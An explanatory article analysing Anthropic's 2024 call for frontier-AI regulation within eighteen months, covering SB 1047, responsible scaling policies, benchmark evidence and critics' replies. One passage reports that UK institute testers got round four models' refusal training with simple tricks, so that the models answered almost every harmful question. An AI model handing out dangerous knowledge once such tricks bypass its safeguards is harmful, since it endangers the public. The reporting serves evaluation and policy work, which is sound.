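# Anthropic's 2024 warning that governments had eighteen months to regulate frontier AI

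## What did Anthropic say in October 2024, and why eighteen months?

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. On 31 October 2024, the company wrote in *The case for targeted regulation*, a post on its website, that "Governments should urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months." Counted from that day, the eighteen months ended on 30 April 2026.

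The post covers only severe risks. Anthropic was worried that people would use AI for cyberattacks or to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and that an AI system might do great damage through its own accidental or autonomous behaviour. Anthropic tied these risks to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing code, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers have mostly defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them, counted in single arithmetic operations. In the United States in 2024, the usual threshold was 10²⁶ operations.

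### Rules and policies before the post

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers of models above that threshold report to the federal government. They had to disclose their training runs, how they protected a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training; whoever copies them can run the model), and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful behaviour out of a model). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was lower, at 10²³ operations. The order also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on testing. It set no safety standard that a model had to meet before release, and any later president could withdraw it. On 5 November 2024, five days after Anthropic's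 post, Donald Trump won the presidential election on a party platform that promised to repeal the order. Anthropic mentioned neither the order nor the election in its post.

Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Apart from the order, existing measures were mostly voluntary, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023. An RSP is a type of safety framework, which is a developer's written policy on severe risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the need for one to governments at the British summit in November 2023. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) asked them to imagine a car industry in which each new model had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed, that nobody had designed into it. In such an industry, it would be sensible to test often and decide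 in advance what to do if the power appeared.

Responsible scaling policies therefore have an "if-then" structure. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance, the company must apply stronger safeguards before it goes on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in the version effective 15 October 2024, had two thresholds. A model would cross the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It would cross the AI research threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI development. The safeguards are grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL). All of Anthropic's models were then under ASL-2,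 a baseline meant to reduce misuse and stop opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires security that protects the model's weights against non-state attackers, and filters on the released model that withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

The policy also required Anthropic to begin a full assessment when a model did notably better than the last one it had fully assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. For cyberattacks, however, the policy set no threshold and promised only "ongoing assessment". This is a little odd, because cyber risk is half of the case for urgency in the October post.

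California came close to making something like this compulsory. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed at the end of August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) the developer of such a model would have had to

- write a safety and security protocol before training, follow it, and publish a redacted copy;
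- protect the model against theft and build in the ability to shut it down fully;
- assess before release whether the model could cause "critical harm", and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours;
- leave employees free to report violations and dangers to the state.

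"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included comparable damage from a model that acted with little human supervision in ways that would be crimes if a person did them, and other harms as grave. The attorney general could sue. If a violation led to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

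Anthropic's position on the bill changed during the summer. It first sent a "Support if Amended" letter, objecting above all to a proposed state body, the Frontier Model Division, that would issue detailed guidance and could lead to enforcement before any harm had happened. The legislature dropped the division and narrowed the scope for enforcement before harm. On 21 August, in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. It most liked the duty of honesty, because some companies had no safety framework, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped any of them from misleading the public about their frameworks or test results. Anthropic still disliked the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm, the unclear role of a state agency in setting rules for auditors, and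 some smaller provisions. Even this lukewarm support set it apart from its competitors. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had written to Wiener with their concerns, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate instead.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, 32 days before Anthropic published its post. His main reason, in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

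### What the post claims

The sentence about eighteen months is in the post's first paragraph, next to the warning that "The window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast." Further down, Anthropic wrote more mildly that "Surgical, careful regulation will soon be needed." These are claims about when governments should act. Anthropic did not predict a catastrophe in the post, by April 2026 or any other date, and acknowledged that "we don't know exactly when the real dangers will arrive".

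Some coverage made this sound stronger. A ZDNET headline referred to catastrophe, and The Digital Speaker's *AI Doomsday or Just Good Policy?*, a short item that referred readers to ZDNET, asked whether regulation would be enough "to prevent a potential AI catastrophe". Anthropic did write about "catastrophic risks" throughout, but when it spelled out the consequence of delay, it warned that waiting might bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that would both hold back progress and fail to prevent the risks.

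As for what the regulation should contain, Anthropic offered the RSP as a "prototype" and named three elements.

The first element of Anthropic's proposal is transparency. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, with its thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers, and a risk evaluation for every new generation of systems. Anthropic added that there should be "some mechanism to verify the accuracy of these statements", without specifying one. The obvious candidate is a third-party audit, in which an independent body checks a developer's claims or models. The August letter had mentioned outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable, but the October post does not mention them.

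Anthropic also argued that the law should give companies a reason to write good frameworks, because a company could comply with a pure disclosure rule by publishing a very weak one. It suggested that regulators could list the threats a framework must address, set the standard it must meet, or compare frameworks and hold to account any company whose framework was plainly weaker than the rest. It said it was unsure about the mechanism. The August letter was more definite here too. It named stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators and insurance, none of which Anthropic mentioned by name in October.

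The last element is simplicity and focus, meaning that rules should impose no burden unrelated to severe risks. This is partly a political argument, which Amodei made at more length on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He described a company that has to hire ten lawyers and run many tests on something obviously harmless. After six months of that, he expected "a durable consensus against regulation", a danger he thought advocates of regulation did not understand well enough.

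The October post asked for much less than Amodei had fifteen months earlier. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests before release. He said such standards might lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development", which might be necessary. Under the October proposal, no government body would test models or hold back their release.

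Anthropic preferred that Congress legislate. A federal law would be uniform, could draw on the government's knowledge of bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and would strengthen the US position in talks with other countries. But the company doubted that Congress would act fast enough, so it wanted work at both the federal and state levels, with state law as the fallback. It noted that a federal law could also pre-empt, or override, state law. It recommended the same three elements to other countries, together with mutual recognition so that a company would not have to satisfy every government separately.

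Anthropic also argued for regulating models rather than uses. This in effect answers Newsom, though the post does not mention his reasons. It said that a regulator cannot list a chatbot's uses in advance, because a chatbot is sold as a general product, and that most business applications give the end user some way to talk to the underlying model and so, in principle, to put it to any use. It added that the underlying model needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, which makes it the easiest thing to find and monitor.

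Newsom's objection applies to the last step. Watching the expensive models is enough only as long as the dangerous models are also the expensive ones. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic itself suspected that bad actors could get harmful biological capabilities out of smaller or task-specific models by adapting them from openly available models that were capable enough. Anthropic would presumably reply that the trouble in such a case starts with the large model someone released, so a rule on large models still covers it. That reply works for derivatives, but not for a small model that someone builds independently and cheaply, a case the post does not address.

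### Where the number may come from

Anthropic did not explain in the post why it chose eighteen months. It came nearest to an explanation when it recalled warning "about a year ago" that frontier models might pose real cyber and CBRN risks within two to three years, and said it believed it was now "substantially closer" to those risks.

The earlier warning is almost certainly Amodei's Senate testimony of 25 July 2023. He spoke of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security over the next 2 to 3 years" and named cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and especially biology, which matches the range of risks in the October post. Anthropic's red-teaming post, published a day after the testimony, gives the same period ("two to three years, rather than five or more") but covers only biology. Amodei's summit remarks of 1 November 2023 best fit the date "about a year ago", but they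 don't specify a number of years. In the Fridman interview, Amodei recalls the testimony, with its two to three years for biology, and also dates it to "about a year ago", which more or less settles the question.

It was in fact fifteen months before the post. Two to three years from July 2023 gives July 2025 to July 2026, so on 31 October 2024 the danger was nine to twenty-one months away, and eighteen months falls in the later part of that range. If one takes "about a year ago" literally and counts from October 2023, the range becomes twelve to twenty-four months, with eighteen exactly in the middle. Someone at Anthropic may have arrived at the number this way, or the match may be a coincidence. Eighteen months also covers all of the 2025 legislative year and a third of the next, which would be an ordinary reason to choose it.

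Anthropic and Amodei gave several other horizons around the same time.

| Statement | Date | What it is about | Period | Resulting dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, Amodei | 25 July 2023 | arrival of serious risks | 2–3 years | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| Red-teaming post, Anthropic | 26 July 2023 | arrival of biological risks | 2–3 years | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| Letter to Newsom, Anthropic | 21 August 2024 | serious misuse | "as little as 1-3 years" | August 2025 to August 2027 |
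| October post, Anthropic | 31 October 2024 | work on a regulatory framework | "over the next year" | by 31 October 2025 |
| October post, Anthropic | 31 October 2024 | government action | eighteen months | by 30 April 2026 |
| Interview, Lex Fridman Podcast | November 2024 | "do something" | in 2025 | by 31 December 2025 |

Near the end of the post, Anthropic also gave a shorter horizon, calling it critical that policymakers, industry and civil society develop a framework together "over the next year". This fits with the eighteen months if the rules took a year to agree and another six months to enact, though Anthropic did not put it that way. Amodei was stricter in the interview, saying that if nothing had happened by the end of 2025, "then I'm going to be worried". He was not worried yet, because the risks had not arrived. He also said he would not be surprised if, during 2025, a model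 reached ASL-3, the level of danger at which Anthropic's own policy required stronger safeguards.

The eighteen months were therefore the loosest of the three deadlines for governments. They were also loose compared with the company's forecasts of danger, since a government that acted on the last day, 30 April 2026, would have acted nine months after the earliest date in Amodei's testimony. Anthropic's own numbers don't support treating that day as the last safe moment.

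The forecast of two to three years was itself a judgement. It drew on more than 150 hours of red-teaming with biosecurity experts, who found that the models of 2023 sometimes gave expert-level answers on harmful biology and that larger models did better. Amodei extrapolated from those findings to a date. He told the senators that one can roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used in training (growing by a factor of 2 to 5 a year), their speed (doubling every one to two years) and the efficiency of the algorithms (doubling every year). Together these imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years, which is too wide a range to settle on a date. Three months later Amodei himself said that the general trend is predictable but that it is "very difficult to predict when AI will acquire specific skills", and he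 included the ability to construct biological weapons among those skills.

### The argument in steps

Anthropic did not lay its case out formally, but it needs three premises:

1. Serious risks from frontier models are near.
2. Good law takes time to make.
3. Rules that governments make in a hurry, after a shock, are worse than rules they make beforehand.

If all three hold, governments should start before the danger is visible.

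Nearly all the evidence in the post concerns how near the risks are. Anthropic cited rising scores on tests of programming and graduate-level science, a finding by the UK AI Safety Institute about expert-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, and unpublished results from its own red team. The evidence is weakest on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other tools such as internet search. Uplift is what makes a capable model dangerous, but Anthropic gave no measurement of it. The post said uplift was "still relatively small" and growing rapidly, almost the same as Anthropic's statement in July 2023 that the effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Both statements may well have been true, but a reader cannot tell from them how much uplift had grown in the fifteen months between them. The phrase "substantially closer" doesn't show this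 either, because it would be true of any forecast with a fixed date once more than a year had passed.

The post cites one example of how slow lawmaking is, SB 1047, which had failed to win enough support, along with a stated worry about the speed of Congress. The bill's text was better evidence. Had Newsom signed it, the yearly audits and the penalties for harmful violations would have begun on 1 January 2026, sixteen months after the legislature's vote, and the state would have had until January 2027 to issue its first update of the computing threshold. A statute passed on 30 April 2026 with the same sixteen-month delay would not have been fully in effect until the end of August 2027, after the end of every period in which Anthropic had expected serious risk to arrive.

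Anthropic asserted that hurried rules are worse, but it gave no example of a bad law that followed a disaster, and some safety laws that followed disasters have worked well. Anthropic had also fairly presented an argument for waiting in its August letter to Newsom. It wrote that the field moves so fast that regulation is urgent, but that for the same reason nobody yet knows what the best safety practices are. It proposed starting with adaptable rules that require a safety process without dictating what is in it, and considering detailed prescriptions later, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". This makes the case for early action more modest and easier to defend, because lawmakers can easily correct a duty to publish a safety framework if it proves mistaken. But such a duty may not prevent much, so the incentives element of the proposal matters a lot, and it is a pity that Anthropic left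 it so vague.

Amodei told Fridman that governments should act even though some companies were already writing safety frameworks. Other companies had none, he said, and the danger remains if three out of five are careful and two are not. He also said that no one should trust companies, including his own, to keep voluntary promises with nobody watching. He denied that the companies were making up the risks to shape the rules in their own interest (regulatory capture).

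### What would count as action

Anthropic must have meant more than a speech, a summit declaration or a set of guidelines when it wrote "take action on AI policy", since any of these would have made the eighteen-month deadline easy to meet. Executive Order 14110, companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and several company frameworks already existed when it published the post, and the European Union's AI Act had been in force since August 2024. Anthropic wrote that "enforceable regulation is also important", because society would want assurance that companies keep their promises. In the interview Amodei said it was very important that some jurisdiction, whether California, the federal government or another state or country, "passes some regulation like this", referring to SB 1047.

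A fair test is therefore whether a government enacted, by 30 April 2026, a binding law that makes frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and risk evaluations, gives somebody the means to check them, and gives the developers a reason to make them good. A transparency law, which requires developers to publish their frameworks and report incidents but sets no safety standard itself, would meet the demand for publication. Whether it met the other two requirements would depend on its provisions for checking and its penalties. A federal statute would be the full success that Anthropic hoped for, and a state statute would be the backstop. Anthropic's post does not specify whether the law also had to be in force by that date, but given the forecasts of danger above, a law that took effect much later would have met the warning's literal terms more than it served its purpose.

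In June 2026, Amodei described the aim more modestly. He wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far focused on steps that keep options open or help the world see what is coming, such as transparency legislation, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. He said these steps were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible".

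## Did the capability evidence support the warning?

The October post gives good evidence of how quickly models were improving. Its evidence about whether they were becoming dangerous is much weaker, because most of it concerns what a model knows or can program, and an attack requires more than knowledge and programming skill.

### Fixing software

For cyber risk, Anthropic cited a programming benchmark, a standard set of test problems. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an "issue", a bug report or feature request on the code-sharing site GitHub that a developer later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the developer's fix, and has to write its own change. It solves the problem only if the changed code passes a set of automated tests that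 the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, and the others check that nothing else has broken. The average project has about 438,000 lines of code and the average fix touches 33 of them, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

Anthropic cited a rise in scores from 1.96% for Claude 2 in October 2023 to 13.5% for Devin in March 2024 and 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Devin, made by Cognition, is a software-writing agent, meaning a model inside a program that lets it take actions, see the results and try again. Each score comes from a different set of problems, and the systems had different tools.

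| System | Score | Problems | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | all 2,294 | a search program picks the files; the model writes one answer and runs nothing |
| Devin | 13.86% | a random 570 of the 2,294 | an agent that browses the code, edits it and runs it, for up to 45 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 49% | the 500 in SWE-bench Verified | an agent with a command line and a file editor |

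Claude 2 got its 1.96% under the worst conditions. The search program ranked files by the words they shared with the issue, and in that setting it found at least one of the files that needed changing in only about 35% of problems. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8%.

Devin could look for the files itself. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) reports that it solved 79 of 570 problems, or 13.86%, so Anthropic's 13.5% looks like a slip. The discrepancy doesn't matter, because a sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points either way. Cognition also warned that Claude 2's scores were not strictly comparable with those of an agent that can move around the code freely.

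Better tools probably account for most of the rise from 1.96% to 13.5%. When Jimenez and colleagues ran Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of Anthropic's next generation, with the same search program that Claude 2 had used, it solved only 3.79%. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on an easier subset of 300 problems ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around it. The gains are still real, since an attacker can also put a model inside an agent, and OpenAI concluded that risk assessments have to allow for such improvements. But the series is a poor guide to how fast the models themselves were improving.

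The change of problems had a larger effect on the final figure. OpenAI had found that some of the original problems were close to impossible. In one, the model's code had to produce a warning with exact wording that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the problems and threw out 68.3% of those for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining problems. Switching to Verified alone doubled GPT-4o's score, from 16% to 33.2% with the same open-source tools.

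If that ratio also held for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its 49% on Verified would correspond to about 24% on the original set. The comparable scores would then be roughly 2%, 14% and 24%, and about 25 of the 35 points between Devin and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would come from the change of problems. This is a rough estimate because the ratio surely differs between models, but it fits the public leaderboard for the original set, where the best agents had reached 20% by early August 2024.

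Anthropic could have used a cleaner comparison. Its *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), published nine days before the October post, reported that the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 33.4% for the June version. The June version's score was almost the same as GPT-4o's 33.2% in August, and the best earlier result by any system was 45%. A separate technical post described the tools behind the 49% and gave the scores of several Anthropic models with those same tools. An improvement of nearly 16 points in four months on one set of problems is fast, and citing it would have made Anthropic's point without suggesting that models had become 25 times better at programming in a year.

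Even the clean comparison is only indirect evidence about cyberattacks. Finding a faulty line in a large, unfamiliar program takes some of the same skill as finding a security hole. But most of the problems are small. The developers who checked them judged that fewer than 10% of those in Verified would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. Breaking into a well-defended organisation, by contrast, involves many steps that depend on one another.

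### Answering science questions

For chemical and biological risk, Anthropic cited GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it briefly. Experts wrote 448 four-option questions and tried to make them "Google-proof". Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing, after spending more than 30 minutes on average with free use of the web. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the right field got 65%. The "hardest section" in Anthropic's post is GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

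On GPQA Diamond, the best score rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 59.4% in June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 77.3% in September 2024 (OpenAI's o1). These scores are easier to compare than the programming scores because the questions stayed the same. If anything, they understate the gain. Assuming a model picks one of the four options at random when it doesn't know the answer, a model that scored 38.8% knew about 18% of the answers, and one that scored 77.3% knew about 70%.

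The human score is less well supported. Anthropic wrote that "human experts score 81.2%" but gave no source. An expert score on Diamond is likely to be too high if it comes from the people whose answers were used to select the questions. Under the selection rule as usually described, those experts would have scored 100%, so the 81.2% must come from some other count, and the rule alone isn't enough to tell how inflated it is.

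A fairer comparison uses experts who had no part in the selection. For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and reported that o1 beat them. These experts scored just under 70%, according to press coverage excerpted by the website Human Progress. The AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, which documents a version of the test that the British institute maintains, lists an expert score of 69.7%. It credits the figure to the original GPQA paper, but the figure probably came from OpenAI, since the two scores are so close.

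o1 scored four points below the 81.2% expert score that Anthropic chose to cite, but it had already passed the other expert score, 70%, by more than seven points when Anthropic published its warning. Citing the higher score made Anthropic's case look weaker.

The overall score also hides large differences between subjects, which OpenAI reported separately.

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
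|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

Scores improved least in biology, the field that worried Anthropic most. The overall rise to 77.3% does not show how much of the gain came from physics. OpenAI added that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

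### The British institute's test

Anthropic also accurately quoted the UK AI Safety Institute's finding that several models answered science questions about as well as PhD-level experts. The quotation comes from *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, a May 2024 report by the institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

The institute tested five publicly available models, which it did not name, on more than 600 questions about basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of lab work. In some ways this was a better test than GPQA. The institute chose topics that matter for security, asked for written answers instead of a choice among four options, and kept the questions private so that no model could have seen them in training. People with PhDs or relevant work experience answered questions from the same set, with web search and up to an hour for each. Most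 of the models did about as well as these people. One model was slightly worse, and another gave incomplete answers more often.

The "on par" finding rests on a comparison with only a few people. Two experts answered each question in basic biology, three answered each one in chemistry and automation, and eleven people each answered a share of the advanced biology questions. Another language model marked the answers. It rarely (less than 1% of the time) accepted an answer that human markers called wrong, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. On those, its agreement with human markers was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while human markers reached 0.8 with each other.

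The main limit of this evidence is that the institute's questions were, in its own words, "focused on knowledge retrieval". It planned to test the planning and execution of longer scientific work next. It was also running uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with people who do not, but it had no results to report. Some of the models already had trouble with practical detail, and sometimes invented functions that do not exist when the institute asked how to program lab robots.

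Anthropic did not cite two other results in the report that bear on its argument, one of which weakens it. The institute gave the models "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player must break into a file or server to find hidden text. The best models solved more than half of the challenges written for high-school students but made almost no progress on the university-level ones. The AI Security Institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate of early 2024 models on apprentice-level cyber tasks at just over 10%. Tasks like these give more direct evidence about cyberattacks than a test of bug-fixing does, but the models were at least five months old when Anthropic wrote its warning, and the company had since released a model that was much better at programming.

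The other result strengthens the argument. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and the institute tried to get round this training in four of the models with fairly simple tricks. All four answered almost every harmful question within five attempts, and the tricks did not noticeably worsen their answers to harmless questions on similar subjects. So if one of these models did have dangerous knowledge, its safeguards would not have kept it from a determined user.

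### What Anthropic's red team found

Anthropic's remaining evidence came from its Frontier Red Team, the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The company reported that current models could "already assist on a broad range of cyber offense-related tasks", and it expected the next generation to do better because those models would be able to plan over many steps. It also reported "continued progress" in the models' CBRN capabilities. It gave no scores, tasks or model names for these claims, so "assist" could cover anything from explaining an error message to writing a working attack.

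Anthropic's admission that uplift was "still relatively small" is believable because it counts against the company's own argument. It also fits Anthropic's earlier reporting on the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American and British institutes tested that model before its release, and Anthropic reported that the baseline ASL-2 safeguards remained appropriate. The warning's urgency depends on the claim that uplift was growing rapidly, and readers had only Anthropic's word for that claim.

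### From test scores to danger

Anthropic linked the scores to danger in one sentence, saying that as models improve, "the potential for misuse is likely to continue on a similar scaling trend". This assumes that danger rises roughly in step with general ability, which could be wrong in two ways.

Something other than a lack of knowledge may hold attackers back. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment, practice in a lab and time to work unnoticed. If novices usually fail at the lab work, a model could go from 39% to 100% on a science test and hardly change the number of people who succeed. But if a novice lacks only one thing, such as a patient expert who can explain why an experiment went wrong, the danger could jump when models learn to provide that help, and a smooth rise in test scores would not predict the jump.

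GPQA comes closer to measuring uplift than most benchmarks because it reports how people did with a search engine. Educated non-experts with web access scored 34% on the full set. A model that scores 77% on Diamond, a subset on which non-experts did especially badly, can clearly tell such people things they would not have found by searching. But this is uplift on exam questions, and nobody had shown publicly that it carried over to making a weapon.

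Critics of early regulation build on this gap. In December 2024, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made their case in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024), which did not mention Anthropic's post. He argued that new rules should address only "marginal risk", meaning danger that AI adds to what existing computer systems already make possible. He granted that new technology sometimes creates such risks, as early internet worms did, and that the worms required a real change in policy. But he thought the discussion of AI's marginal risks still rested on research questions and hypotheticals. Until that changed, he argued, the laws and practices that governments had developed over decades for computer systems would be enough for AI.

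The objection is strong when applied to Anthropic's post. An attacker in 2024 already had textbooks, journals, search engines and hacking tools, and by Anthropic's own account a frontier model added little to them. The benchmarks could not show that this was changing, because they measured what a model could do without comparing it to what an attacker could do without the model. Lawmakers who act without that evidence have to guess which abilities will matter, and a wrong guess can do harm. Casado cites the attempt to put backdoors into phones and encryption, which he thinks failed and may have made security worse. He works for an investor in technology companies and has an obvious interest in light regulation, but that doesn't make his reasoning wrong.

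His evidence that AI is safe is much weaker. He pointed out that people had called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, that far more powerful models had since done little harm, and that deepfakes had not swung the 2024 presidential election. These examples show that some alarms were false, but they can't settle whether Anthropic's was. Anthropic also believed that uplift was small in 2024, so both sides expected little harm that year, and little occurred.

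They disagree mainly about timing. Anthropic wanted "to make the critical preparations well in advance" because it did not know when the dangers would arrive. Waiting for proof of marginal risk is safe only if legislators can pass a law and bring it into effect between the first clear proof and the first serious harm. For SB 1047, that would have taken well over a year. Casado gave no reason to expect that much notice, and Anthropic published nothing that would let anyone estimate how much there would be. Without such an estimate, it makes sense to prepare early, provided the preparation imposes little burden and is easy to undo.

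The strength of evidence needed therefore depends on the rule. Publishing risk evaluations requires fairly little of a developer, and it would produce the information that Casado said was missing, since the companies hold most of the test results. Anthropic partly shared his principle. In discussing openly released models, it said that regulation should focus on "empirically measured risks", and it wanted quick tests that would spare harmless models further delay. The evidence of October 2024 was enough to justify a duty to publish, but a binding safety standard needed more, because a regulator would have had to decide how much protection to demand against a threat whose size nobody had publicly measured.

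### Where the two benchmarks stand now

The scores kept rising until neither test could be used to distinguish the best models. By February 2026, the best result on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. That month OpenAI, which had helped to create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. It explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

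OpenAI had examined 138 of the 500 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, mostly tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution or checked for features that the description didn't mention. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The research group Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

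OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. Given a few hints, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

It is unclear how much this affected the scores in Anthropic's post. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about equally well on problems from before and after the start of that year, which suggests that memorised answers were not helping much at the time. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that models had probably seen some of the material, but it did not measure the effect. Faulty tests would have lowered the 49% score.

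Scores on GPQA Diamond have also reached their ceiling. In late April 2026, just before the eighteen months ended, the highest score in There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, a list of mostly developer-reported results, was 94.4%, for GPT-5.4 Pro. That is about eleven wrong answers out of 198. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 94.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 94.2%, differences too small to be meaningful on a test of this length. The British institute's run in December 2025 gives some independent support, with 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. In the same run, GPT-5.1 got only 65.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 71.7%, but they probably had little or no time to reason, since they finished in two and five minutes while Gemini took seventy. Vals AI, a company that compares models, has moved the benchmark to its archive.

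## How did commentators receive the warning?

Commentators on the October post argued about what Anthropic wanted governments to do and what the company stood to gain from it, but few disputed the post's test scores.

### How the press turned the warning into a countdown

The Digital Insider's *Anthropic urges AI regulation to avoid catastrophes* kept close to Anthropic's wording and described the next 18 months as critical for policymakers to act. PYMNTS went further in *Anthropic Pushes for Regulations as Britain Launches AI Testing Platform*, writing that governments had "just 18 months to implement effective regulation before risks escalate", which puts a date on the danger as well as on the duty to act. The technology site Geeky Gadgets used the heading "AI Apocalypse in 18 Months", which was more extreme than ZDNET's catastrophe headline, in an otherwise fairly mild summary. It also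 counted deepfakes among the dangers, although Anthropic had explained in its post that it was leaving them out to focus on risks that existing regulation did not address well.

Reading the warning as a countdown to catastrophe changes what would prove Anthropic wrong, because it would be wrong if 30 April 2026 passed without a disaster. Anthropic had advised governments to act by that date, and a government that did nothing would have ignored this advice whether or not anything had gone wrong by then. The countdown reading also makes the later accusation of fear-mongering easier to believe.

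The post drew very little discussion, even on forums where one might expect it. On LessWrong, where the dangers of AI are a main subject, a user posted its opening sections as *Anthropic—The case for targeted regulation*. A copy of that page from August 2026 shows no comments. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, Anthropic's post got five points. The presidential election five days later probably drew most people's attention away. The post also didn't include a bill for people to argue about, as they had with SB 1047.

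Several better-known people responded on X. The website Texxr has collected their posts, but no established news outlet seems to have quoted them, so their wording is less certain than that of the published articles.

### The opponents

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the post a "naked grab for regulatory capture". He had been making this accusation against AI companies since at least 2023, when Confino, in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate*, reported that he regarded large companies that asked for AI regulation as "bootleggers". The word comes from a story economists tell about bans on selling alcohol, which Baptists support because they believe in them and bootleggers support because they profit from them. Andreessen accepted that some people's worries about AI were sincere, but thought that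 companies were using those worries to influence the rules.

On 5 November 2024, five days after Anthropic's post, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) discussed a joint policy statement that their firm, a16z, had recently made with the leaders of Microsoft, in *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*.

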